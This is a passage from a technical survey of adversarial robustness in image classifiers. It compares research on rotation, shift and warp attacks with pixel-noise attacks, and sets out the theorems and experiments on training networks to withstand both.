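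House numbers fit the theorem's assumptions fairly well, because many are tilted in the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the penalised worst-of-10 network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Most CIFAR-10 test pictures are upright, so learning to handle tilted ones helps little there and uses some of the network's capacity. The theorem does not rule out this loss, because it describes the best possible classifier, not the one training finds from 50,000 pictures.

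### Building the invariance into the network

A convolution is *equivariant* to shifts, which means that when the input shifts, the output shifts with it. Rotation-equivariant networks extend this property to rotations. The G-ResNet44 that Yang and colleagues tested applies each filter at four right angles and in mirror image, so rotating the picture by 90° only rearranges the network's internal values. The design does not cover angles in between, such as 30°. Under grid search on CIFAR-10, the network scored 16.85% without rotated training pictures and 71.64% with them, the latter at a clean accuracy of 93.08%. An ordinary ResNet trained on random rotations scored 58.29%, so the design helps a lot, but adding the KL penalty to the ordinary network helped slightly more. The penalty also works for transformations that nobody has designed a network for.

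*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports a similar benefit. Equivariance reduced the success rate of attacks by 33% for rotations and 19% for rotations combined with shifts. One of the paper's designs, which handles small local rotations of any angle, also tended to be more accurate under stAdv's flow fields.

Another approach is to estimate how far the picture has moved and undo the movement. Yang and colleagues trained one network to predict the rotation and shift, and a second to classify the corrected picture. The combination reached only 43% to 45% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they instead subtracted the predicted movement from the attacker's and transformed the original picture once by the difference, accuracy rose to 83% or 84%. A real defender could not do this, because it requires the original picture and the attacker's exact rotation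 and shift. But the result suggests that the predictions were good and that most of the damage came from transforming the picture twice, which loses more of it at the borders.

The usual change to help a network withstand shifts is *anti-aliasing*, which blurs each layer's values before subsampling them. *Making convolutional networks shift-invariant again* (2019) found that this raised ImageNet accuracy across several network designs and made their outputs more stable under shifts. Azulay and Weiss showed that later layers can undo part of the benefit.

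### Wider rotations and weaker noise resistance

All of these methods improve accuracy under rotations and shifts, but they can also make a network easier to fool with pixel noise. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Can we have it all?* by training a series of networks on random rotations, raising the maximum angle from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°, and attacking each network with PGD noise. They also tested with random rotations, so their spatial results measure average-case rather than worst-case robustness.

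As the range of training rotations (θ) grew, the networks' predictions withstood larger rotations but changed more easily under noise. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and for rotation-equivariant networks. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that accuracy on MNIST under PGD noise fell from about 65% with no rotations to 20% with the full range. The average distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary shrank from about 5 to below 4.

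None of these networks had any defence against noise, however, so they had little accuracy under noise to lose. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, a standard network (VGG16, an older convolutional design) kept 0.05% accuracy when trained without rotations and 0.00% when trained with the full range. The difference shows only at smaller limits. At 2/255, noise already changed the full-range network's prediction on more than half the images.

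In the reverse experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained networks against increasingly strong PGD noise. As the noise limit rose, random rotations left the predicted label unchanged less often. Accuracy under rotation fell less sharply, at least when the rotations covered the full circle. Noise training at 8/255 lowered VGG16's accuracy under random rotations from 33.99% to 33.07%, and its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.89% to 80.08%. Relative to its accuracy on unaltered images, the noise-trained network therefore lost slightly less from rotation than the standard one.

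The conflict is much clearer when one network has to learn both. The networks below are all VGG16s trained on CIFAR-10, with noise up to 8/255 and random rotations up to 180°.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD noise | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| Both at once | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
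| Curriculum | 64.96% | 36.01% | 61.41% |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

Training a network on noise and rotations in sequence fails because the later training erases what the network learned first. Compared with training on noise alone, training on both at once raises accuracy by 21 points under rotations, but lowers it by 12 points under noise and 25 points on unaltered images.

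Kamath and colleagues' curriculum, CuSP, widens the rotation range (120°, 150°, 180°) and raises the noise limit (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) each time the learning rate drops. It beat training on both at once in all three columns. Raising only the noise limit in stages, with rotations at full range throughout, gave 61.07% under rotations and 62.17% on unaltered images, so the gradual noise accounts for most of the curriculum's gains in those two columns. On a ResNet18, the curriculum raised accuracy under rotations by 4 points and under noise by less than 1. It reduces the conflict between the two tasks, but the curriculum networks trained with PGD are at best still several points less accurate under noise than those trained on noise alone.

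### What the theorem limits

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial two-class task. One strong feature matches the label y = ±1 with probability p. The other d features are weak: each has random noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of +2y/√d or −2y/√d, with the signs set by a fixed code. A "rotation" shifts the weak features cyclically and leaves the strong one in place. An attacker who can change each value by 4/√d can reverse the mean of every weak feature, which makes them all point to the wrong class. The theorem states that if accuracy under such noise is at least 1 − η, then accuracy under random rotations is at most

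η · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.7, a classifier with 60% accuracy under noise can reach at most 93% accuracy under rotations. If its accuracy under noise is 70%, the maximum under rotations drops to 70%, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

The supplement derives the same upper bound for unrotated data. In this task, noise robustness therefore conflicts with accuracy whether or not the inputs are rotated, and the theorem does not show that it reduces accuracy more on rotated inputs than on unaltered ones. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a more direct theorem on the conflict between noise robustness and spatial robustness.

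### How shift invariance can help a noise attack

Ignoring position can itself make a classifier fragile, as a simpler example shows. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses two classes of one image each, a white dot (value 1) and a black dot (value −1) in the same place on a grey background (value 0). A linear classifier that uses the dot's position can put its boundary halfway between the two images, at an L2 distance of 1 from each.

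Now suppose the dot can be anywhere and the label must stay the same. The best linear classifier weighs all positions equally, so it uses only the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. An attacker can bring the white-dot image's sum to zero by darkening each of its d pixels by 1/d. The L2 size of that change is √(d · 1/d²) = 1/√d. For a 28 × 28 image, this is 1/28, and each pixel changes by only 1/784. Singla and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear classifier treats all circular shifts alike, the gap between its classes depends only on the sums of the pixel values. For the two dots, they prove the same for idealised, infinitely wide networks, and ordinary trained networks behaved similarly.

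One test on real images changed only the amount of circular padding around the picture in a small MNIST network. With more padding, the share of images that kept their label under a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, but accuracy under PGD noise fell. Tests on larger datasets compared whole architectures. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that is less consistent under shifts, withstood noise better than ResNets, as did vision transformers. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ in far more than shift invariance.

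Shift invariance does not always make a network easier to fool. Singla and colleagues also built two classes of waves, one with odd frequencies and one with even. Shifting a wave produces a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which the class already contains, so the shifts bring the classes no closer together. With 50 waves per class, fooling a shift-invariant network took an average L2 change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random patterns, the averages were 0.033 for the shift-invariant network and 0.113 for the fully connected one.

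*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that reducing aliasing made classifiers more robust to attack, even though anti-aliasing also makes a network more consistent under shifts, which ought to weaken it against noise. The explanation may be that subsampling without a blur can turn a very fine pattern into a coarse one that later layers respond to, which an attacker can exploit with pixel noise. Blurring removes both this weakness and the sensitivity to shifts. Averaging over all positions, as in the dot example, discards information that separated the classes. A design's effect on noise robustness probably depends on which of these it does more, but this is a guess.

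Later work on combined training found a much smaller trade-off than Kamath and colleagues did. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) used worst-of-10 within TRADES, a form of adversarial training with the same KL penalty that Yang and colleagues used. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts alone had 95.46% accuracy on unaltered images and 82.31% under grid search, compared with 93.68% and 25.94% for standard training. Both networks had 0% accuracy under PGD noise.

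A network trained on noise alone kept 53.01% accuracy under a strong noise attack and 18.51% under grid search. Another network, trained on a random alternation of noise, transformations and the two combined, scored 49.45% and 76.01%. Its accuracy was more than 57 points higher under grid search, less than 4 points lower under noise and about 1 point lower on clean images. The two groups' results most likely differ because Rowe and colleagues limited the range of rotations, while Kamath and colleagues required the network to recognise a photograph at any angle. Kamath and colleagues also added noise to every rotated training image, whereas many of the alternating network's training images had only one kind of change.

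## A proof that noise robustness and spatial robustness can exclude each other

Kamath et al. and Rowe et al. each found that a network trained on both noise and rotations withstood each attack less well than a network trained for that attack alone. A better training method might remove this loss, unless the data make it unavoidable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed artificial data for which no classifier can avoid the loss, however many examples it learns from.

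They call two kinds of attack *mutually exclusive perturbations* if no classifier beats guessing on average against the two. With two classes, this means that the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2 for every possible classifier. (Their general definition puts the limit at one divided by the number of classes, which equals the error of guessing only when there are two.)

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

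Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features, which stand in for pixels. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ sits at a known position and follows a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The other d features are weak. Each has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where

η = α/√d.

If α = 2 and d = 10,000, about the number of pixels in a 100 × 100 greyscale picture, then η is 0.02, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. The strong feature is a single pixel with mean y and standard deviation 0.5, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

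The noise attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from every weak feature of an input labelled +1 moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, and the summing classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same noise lowers the mean of x₀ only from 1 to 0.96, so a classifier that reads x₀ alone still has 97.3% accuracy.

For the rotation-translation attacker, the features lie on a grid. All the weak features have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no statistical difference, and a rotation or shift matters only because it moves x₀. The attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, where N = 7 × 7 = 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction.

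Moving x₀ hardly affects the summing classifier, because exchanging one feature for another changes a sum of about 200 by a unit or two. The x₀ classifier uses only the value at one fixed position, and the shift puts a weak feature there. Each of the 48 weak features within reach has a 49% chance of having the wrong sign, and the attacker needs only one that does. The attack fails only if all 48 have the right sign, which happens in far fewer than one in a trillion inputs.

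| Classifier | Unaltered | Noise of 0.04 | Worst shift, N = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads x₀ | 97.7% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Sums the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Using both sources of evidence raises accuracy on unaltered inputs to 99.8%, but the same noise then lowers it to about 48%.

### Why no classifier can withstand both

The table leaves open whether some cleverer classifier could resist both attacks. Theorem 2 rules this out. For every classifier,

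½ · (error under noise + error under rotation-translation) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N),

where O(1/√N) is a shortfall that halves each time the number of positions quadruples. Because of this shortfall, Tramèr and Boneh describe the two attacks as "nearly" mutually exclusive.

The argument is simplest if the attacker can reverse the sign of x₀ directly. Adding the noise to an input labelled +1 leaves the strong feature indicating +1 but makes the weak ones indicate −1. Reversing x₀ in an input labelled −1 produces the same combination. The two results have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1. Tramèr and Boneh first prove this for L∞ noise paired with L1 noise, which limits only the total size of the changes, so the attacker can change x₀ alone.

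A shift cannot reverse x₀, but it can move another value into position 0. For an input labelled −1, the attacker wants a value there that is typical of the other class, around +1. About a dozen of the 48 weak features in reach lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and any of them will do. The displaced x₀, probably near −1, hardly stands out among the weak features, because about a dozen of them have similar values. It becomes harder to detect as the number of positions grows, and the 1/√N term measures how detectable it remains.

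Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound by simulation for N = 49 and α = 2. Separate classifiers can each keep their error under 10% against one of the attacks, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two. Its two errors therefore sum to at least about 85%, so a classifier with 97.3% accuracy under noise can have at most about 18% accuracy under shifts. With ImageNet's usual limit of 24 pixels, N would be 49 × 49 = 2,401. The gap between the minimum average error and 50% would then be a seventh as large, raising that minimum to about 49%.

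### A little of each attack

So far the attacker has had to choose between noise and a shift. Tramèr and Boneh also consider what they call *affine attacks*, in which the attacker divides one budget between noise and shifts, for example half the usual noise limit and half the usual positions.

Against a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features and checks its sign, mixing two kinds of Lp noise is no more effective than using the stronger kind alone. If full-strength L∞ noise lowers the correct label's lead by 3 and full-strength L1 noise lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, less than the 3 from L∞ noise alone. The mixture's effect is always a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

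Shifts do not scale down like this, because an attacker who can choose among 49 positions uses only one. If the most harmful position is close by, a much smaller budget does the same damage. The proof of Theorem 4 relies on this to show that the mixed attack causes strictly more errors than either attack alone, provided the linear classifier's weights are all positive and the weight on x₀ is the largest.

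The proof constructs an input where the correct label leads by 1.1. Full-strength noise and the best of the 49 positions each lower the lead by 1, so neither attack succeeds alone. The best position is the first on the list, so reaching it takes only 2/49 of the spatial budget, which leaves 47/49 of the noise budget. That noise lowers the lead by another 0.96, for a total of 1.96, and the label flips. Theorem 4 guarantees that such inputs occur but does not quantify how often.

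Against non-linear classifiers, even a mixture of Lp attacks can be stronger than either attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh give a case in which one non-linear classifier keeps its error below 35% against an attacker who picks either L∞ or L1 noise, yet every classifier has at least 50% error against a mixture of the two. The attacker uses part of the L∞ budget to bring the mean of each weak feature to zero and part of the L1 budget to set x₀ to zero, so the input no longer depends on the label.

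### "Max" and "avg" training

To see whether real images behave the same way, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on both L∞ noise and rotation-translations. The noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the usual limit for that dataset. Rotations went up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels. In "max" training, the network learns from whichever attacked version of an image has the higher loss, while in "avg" training it learns from both.

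The tests used 1,000 images, with repeated PGD for noise and a grid search for transformations. An image counts under "either attack" only if the network withstands each attack separately. The last row shows the best possible result for a single network that matched both specialists and failed on the same images under both attacks.

| Training | MNIST, either attack | MNIST, average | CIFAR-10, either attack | CIFAR-10, average |
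|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Noise only | 0.2% | 45.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Rotation-translation only | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Avg | 82.9% | 87.3% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Max | 83.8% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| No conflict | 91.4% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

The networks trained on one attack behave much like the two toy classifiers. On MNIST, the noise-trained network has 91.4% accuracy under noise and 0.2% under transformations, while the transformation-trained network has 0.0% and 94.6%. Joint training does much better than the theorem allows on the toy data, where average accuracy with 49 positions is capped at about 57.5%. The "max" network reaches 87.6% on MNIST and 72.4% on CIFAR-10. On these real images, the conflict lowers accuracy by roughly 4 to 8 points, which is far from mutual exclusion. Any difference between "max" and "avg" is too small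 to detect with 1,000 images.

The loss does not seem to be limited to spatial transformations. Joint training on L∞ and L1 noise left CIFAR-10 accuracy 5.1 points below the no-conflict figure, compared with 5.3 points for L∞ noise and transformations.

Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their attacked training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not find features that withstand both attacks. That may be right, but the perfect training accuracy also shows that the network was large enough to resist both attacks on 50,000 images. The errors appeared on new images. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not cover this gap between training and new images, which more training data might narrow.

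A program could check each CIFAR-10 picture for the black areas that a rotation or shift leaves, then send pictures that have them to the transformation-trained network and the rest to the noise-trained one. This would achieve the full 76.8% average, but "avg" training did not find this shortcut, and the resulting network reached only 73.0%. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a possible hint of a limitation in adversarial training. It also exposes a weakness in the average as a measure, because the shortcut would probably fail on a rotated picture with added noise.

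On MNIST, the "max" network's failures overlap considerably. It has 89.6% accuracy under noise and 85.6% under transformations. If the failures were independent, it would withstand both attacks on 76.7% of images, but it withstands both on 83.8%. Some images are apparently easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

The affine attack's results match what the theory predicts for linear classifiers. The attack tries random transformations within a scaled-down range, adds noise within the remaining budget and keeps the worst result. Against the "max" networks, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Resistance to noise and rotation separately is therefore a poor guide to resistance when an attacker combines them.

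### Full-strength noise on a rotated picture

Rowe and colleagues object that the affine attack is too weak. People can't see faint noise added to a rotated picture, so an attacker who rotates a picture doesn't need to reduce the noise to hide it.

Engstrom and colleagues had already run full-strength PGD on top of a grid search, and the accuracy losses were roughly additive, as mentioned earlier. If noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and transformations alone lower it by 30, the combination lowers it by about 50. An attacker limited to one of the two per image would do that much damage only if no image were vulnerable to both.

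Rowe and colleagues prove a stronger result than Theorem 4 for nearly the same toy data. If the attacker can move x₀ to d/8 positions and then add noise of 2η to everything, no linear classifier exceeds 50% accuracy. The noise makes the weak features point to the wrong label, so a linear classifier should ignore every position that x₀ cannot reach. It has to weight the reachable positions equally, or the attacker will move x₀ to the position with the least weight. But then it also adds up the weak features at those positions, which point to the wrong label.

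In the earlier example with N = 49, x₀ contributes 0.96 on average after the noise. The 48 weak features contribute −0.02 each, or −0.96 in total, so the two cancel and the classifier can only guess. The theorem assumes a longer reach of d/8, which is about 128 positions for a 32 × 32 greyscale picture, compared with 49 for shifts of up to three pixels.

That theorem does not cover deep networks, and Rowe and colleagues measured how much better they do. They limited the noise on CIFAR-10 to about 8/255. For the combined attack, they found the worst transformation on a grid of 300, then added optimised noise to only that transformed image. A different transformation might be a better starting point for noise, so the true accuracies may be lower than those they measured.

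| Training | MNIST, either attack | MNIST, combined | CIFAR-10, either attack | CIFAR-10, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.48% | 0.01% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| Max | 91.25% | 44.52% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Combined attacks only | 88.25% | 58.21% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| Random alternation | 90.33% | 61.74% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

The "max" row is the most worrying because its CIFAR-10 network withstands noise and transformations applied separately on half the test images, but applied together on only one in seven. Random alternation, which switches between noise, transformations and the combination, more than doubles the figure for combined attacks and barely lowers the one for separate attacks.

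Alternation also beats training on combined attacks alone, even against the combined attack. Combined examples may be so hard that a network learns less from them, which would fit Kamath and colleagues' finding that it helps to increase the difficulty gradually. On one graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours to train with alternation, compared with 50 for "max", which computes both attacks for every image.

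### What the toy data share with photographs

Theorem 2 covers every possible classifier, including a person looking at a picture. People easily recognize what is in a photograph with faint noise or a tilt of a few degrees. If photographs had the structure of the toy data, a slightly noisy picture of a cat would be nearly indistinguishable from a slightly shifted picture of a dog, and nobody could label either. So the theorem's conclusion can't hold for photographs, at least at the perturbation limits in common use.

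The toy noise also makes the label hard to determine from the input, which pixel noise on a photograph is not supposed to do. After the attack, the strong feature favours the correct label about as much as the weak ones favour the wrong label, so even an observer who knew the exact formula behind the data would usually be close to undecided. The label remains y because the set-up defines it that way. Tramèr and colleagues, who take the correct label to be whatever people see, would hesitate to call this a fair attack.

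Tramèr and Boneh write that such toy distributions are much simpler than real data and "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the toy data. If so, the conflict comes from what networks learn from images, and a different way of learning might avoid it.

Some evidence supports that hypothesis. Sun and colleagues compared networks trained on Caltech-256 using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. Noise-trained networks depended on relatively few pixels, mostly along the object's outline, while networks trained on rotations and shifts depended on many pixels spread smoothly across the picture. This is roughly the difference between relying on x₀ and summing the weak features. Saliency maps show only roughly what a network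 uses, but the match is closer than one might expect from such a crude model.

The analogy does not extend to small flow fields, since noise training helped against them in the same study. The toy model would not predict a conflict there either, because the theorem is about attacks that move a feature far from its usual position. A displacement of a quarter of a pixel barely moves x₀, so N is close to 1 and a bound of ½ − O(1/√N) is too loose to rule anything out.

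Later theory uses different assumptions, but its data are not much closer to photographs. Kamath and colleagues use toy data in which the weak features move instead of the strong one. For some versions of these data, the best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate after a shift, even though a classifier designed for the shifted inputs would reach 97%. Shifts can therefore lower accuracy there even when no attacker chooses them. As noted earlier, though, the conflict that Kamath and colleagues prove applies equally to unshifted inputs.

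Researchers have not settled whether spatial robustness helps or hurts noise robustness in real networks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) is motivated by the hope that building rotation and scale symmetry into convolutions will make networks more resistant to attack without adversarial training, and it describes the relationship as underexplored. The theorem does not rule this out, since a network that starts out poor at both kinds of robustness may improve at both.

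Training on combinations can also work for more than two kinds of change. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined rotation with changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and let the attack choose their order. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on these combinations withstood the single attacks and their mixtures much better than networks trained on L∞ noise alone.

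## Training against warps and pixel noise together

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem rules out very little for small local warps, so only experiments can settle whether one network can withstand both such warps and pixel noise. So far, Kang and colleagues have had poor results with joint training, but another group has reported that it improved accuracy against each kind of attack.

### Every network under every attack

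*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against different attacks and tested each network against all of them. Pixel noise was limited to 8/255 in L∞ or 1 in L2, and the warps came from a version of stAdv with a fixed limit. "All four" in the table means both kinds of noise, stAdv and a recolouring attack. The last two rows are for a method explained below.

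| Training | Unaltered | L∞ noise | L2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| All four, one at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
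| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% |

Training on one kind of noise helps considerably against the other, but robustness barely transfers between noise and warps. The noise-trained networks keep 5% to 8% accuracy under stAdv, and the stAdv-trained network has almost no robustness to noise.

Laidlaw and colleagues used human viewers to check whether the attacks on ImageNet-100 were too large. Each viewer saw two pictures for a second each and judged whether they were the same. Viewers called 11% of the pairs with L∞ noise of 4/255 different, along with 17% of the stAdv pairs and 4% of the identical pairs. At these roughly matched limits, the L∞-trained network had 55.7% accuracy under noise and 4.6% under stAdv, while the stAdv-trained network had 2.6% under noise and 65.3% under stAdv. L2 training gave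 22.8% accuracy under stAdv, which was better than on CIFAR-10.

Training on all four attacks gives a compromise that depends on how the losses are combined. Averaging them favours noise and taking the highest favours warps, but neither network matches the specialised networks' accuracies of 49.0% and 53.9%. Picking one attack at random for each training step left the network with 1.2% accuracy under stAdv, less than L∞ training alone achieved. Rowe and colleagues got their best results by alternating randomly between noise and rotations, so that method does not carry over to every set of attacks.

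### Training on a perceptual distance

The perceptual networks never saw a stAdv image in training. They trained against any change that stayed within a limit on LPIPS, the distance that compares a network's internal activations on two pictures. If φ(x) is the list of all the activations, suitably scaled, the attack looks for

max over x′ of L(x′, y), subject to ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

The search can change every pixel freely. It maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty for each unit of LPIPS distance beyond ε, and this per-unit penalty grows tenfold during the search. The LPIPS distance is computed from the activations of either the network being trained ("own distance") or a pretrained AlexNet.

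An L∞ limit large enough to include a quarter-pixel shift of a sharp edge would also allow noise strong enough to ruin the picture. A network's activations change much less under such a shift, because the edge is still there. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured five kinds of attack, the Lp distances differed enormously, while the LPIPS distances were similar. A single LPIPS ball of moderate size can therefore include most of these attacks. On ImageNet-100, L2 noise and stAdv succeeded on sets of images that overlapped only partly, but a perceptual attack succeeded on nearly all the images in both sets.

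The perceptual network trained with AlexNet's distance was even more accurate against stAdv than the stAdv-trained network, at 64.5% to 53.9%. Much of this advantage came from weak stAdv training. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the warp limit in that training, the stAdv-trained network reached 76.1% against stAdv and 83.9% on unaltered images. They suggest that a wider range of perturbations in training helps a network generalise even within one type of attack. The number of search steps may also matter. Training used 10 steps per image and testing used 200, so a network trained at the nominal limit probably never encountered warps as harmful as those in the test. On ImageNet-100, the stAdv-trained network was still more accurate against stAdv, at 65.3% to 51.3% for the better perceptual network.

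On CIFAR-10, the perceptual networks' broader protection comes with lower accuracy elsewhere. They score 12 to 23 points lower on clean images than a network with standard training, and about 20 points lower under L∞ noise than the network trained against that noise. Their protection against warps also depends heavily on ε. With the network's own distance, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.4 cut accuracy under stAdv from 46.4% to 10.3%, while accuracy under L∞ noise stayed near 30% and clean accuracy rose by less than two points. With AlexNet's distance, raising ε from 0.7 to 1.0 increased accuracy under stAdv from 33.2% to 64.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.6%. The test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, so training with ε = 1.0 nearly covered that distance.

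So perceptual training covers unseen warps only if its limit is large enough, and a designer who has never seen the warps has no sure way to choose that limit. The trained networks are also vulnerable to perceptual attacks within the limit, the strongest of which left the two CIFAR-10 networks with 2.1% and 9.8% accuracy. But perceptual training takes only about a quarter as long as training on all four attacks with average or highest loss.

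### Joint training on noise and elastic warps

Kang and colleagues used "max" training to harden ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against both L∞ noise and their Elastic attack. The table gives each network's UAR against Elastic, where a score of 100 means it does as well as networks trained against that attack at each attack size.

| Elastic budget in training | Elastic only | Joint with L∞ noise |
|---|---|---|
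| 2 pixels | 68 | 63 |
| 4 pixels | 81 | 65 |
| 8 pixels | 91 | 43 |

Joint training stalls at 4 pixels and then collapses. Even its best score, 65, is below that of the weakest elastic specialist.

A network that is too small to resist both attacks should fail on its own training images. That did not happen when Kang and colleagues trained networks jointly on noise of 8/255 and warps of 4 pixels:

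| Network | Noise, training images | Warps, training images | Noise, new images | Warps, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first run | 90% | 89% | 35% | 74% |
| ResNet-50, second run | 89% | 90% | 47% | 44% |
| ResNet-101 | 90% | 91% | 49% | 46% |

All three networks learned to classify about nine in ten attacked training images correctly, but they did poorly on new ones. The best specialist networks reach 66.9% under this much noise and 75.6% under warps of this size. In another joint run, accuracy on new images fell as training went on, the usual sign of overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh's networks, trained on noise and rotations, fitted their training images perfectly.

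The 74% in the first row is odd because it nearly matches the elastic specialist and is 30 points above the repeat run. Kang and colleagues also write that ResNet-101 did a few points better than ResNet-50, which fits the second run but not the first run's result on warps. Either joint training is very unstable or the 74% is a misprint. The case for overfitting doesn't depend on that figure, because the gap under noise is at least 40 points in every row.

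The same problem can occur when combining two kinds of pixel noise. Joint training on L∞ and L1 noise also did worse than training on L1 alone, especially at large budgets. Joint training on L∞ and L2 noise worked much better, with scores of 80 and 87 at limits of 8/255 and 2400 (L2 on the 0–255 brightness scale). This suggests that joint training gets harder as the two perturbation sets become more different, though the evidence covers only three pairs.

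If overfitting is the problem, more varied training pictures might help. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture and uses no attack. Its elastic score was 38.8, compared with 24.9 for a plain ResNet-50, and its L∞ score was 6.1, compared with 2.7. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was also about a point higher. Both attack scores are low compared with those of adversarially trained networks. None of these experiments combined AugMix with joint training.

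### Warp and noise in one picture

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, reached a more hopeful result by putting a warp and noise into the same training image:

x′ = T(x, f) + δ,

where T warps x by the flow field f and δ is the noise. No arrow may be longer than 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, and δ stays within 8/255. There is no smoothness penalty.

Each step of the search has two passes. The first computes the gradient with respect to the arrows, moves each arrow a fixed distance along its gradient, and shortens any that exceed the limit. The second rebuilds the image with the new warp, computes a fresh gradient, and updates the noise as PGD does. Training then uses the image the search produces. On CIFAR-10, the tests below used 20 steps each.

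| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Warps | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps: noise | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Several steps: warps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Several steps: joint | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| One step: noise | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| One step: warps | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| One step: joint | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

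The claim that joint training improves both kinds of robustness rests on the last three rows, where the search in training took a single step. In those rows, the joint network beats the noise specialist under noise and the warp specialist under warps. With several steps, it beats the noise specialist under noise by 5.5 points but trails the warp specialist under warps by 10.6, and its accuracy on clean images is 9 points below that of the less accurate specialist. Part of the gain under noise may come from longer training, because Zhang and Wang trained the networks that saw warps for 300 passes over the data and the several-step noise network for 100.

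The one-step rows may be unreliable, because a network trained on one-step attacks can learn to make a one-step search fail without becoming much more robust. The one-step joint network kept 88.7% accuracy under a single gradient step, 64.0% under 20 steps and 52.7% under 100, so the 20-step test was far from the worst case. Another network, for which Zhang and Wang updated warp and noise in one pass, was more accurate under the single-step attack (95.5%) than on unaltered pictures (91.8%). Strangely, training on noise of 2/255 and warps of 0.1 pixels gave higher accuracy against the full-strength test noise (68.7%) than training at full strength did.

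Attacks made on a separately trained copy of the joint network were much weaker than direct ones, which counts in the method's favour. If the direct attacks had failed only because the network hid its gradients, the transferred attacks might well have done better. But the tests did not include AutoAttack, the stronger suite that Laidlaw and colleagues used for noise a year later. A cautious reader would rely on the several-step rows, where joint training more than doubled accuracy against the combined attack but noticeably lowered accuracy on clean images and under warps alone.

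The gains are smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, joint training added 3.4 points under noise and 5.0 under warps compared with one-step noise training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it added 1.3 points under noise and 3.6 under warps.

### Weighting four losses

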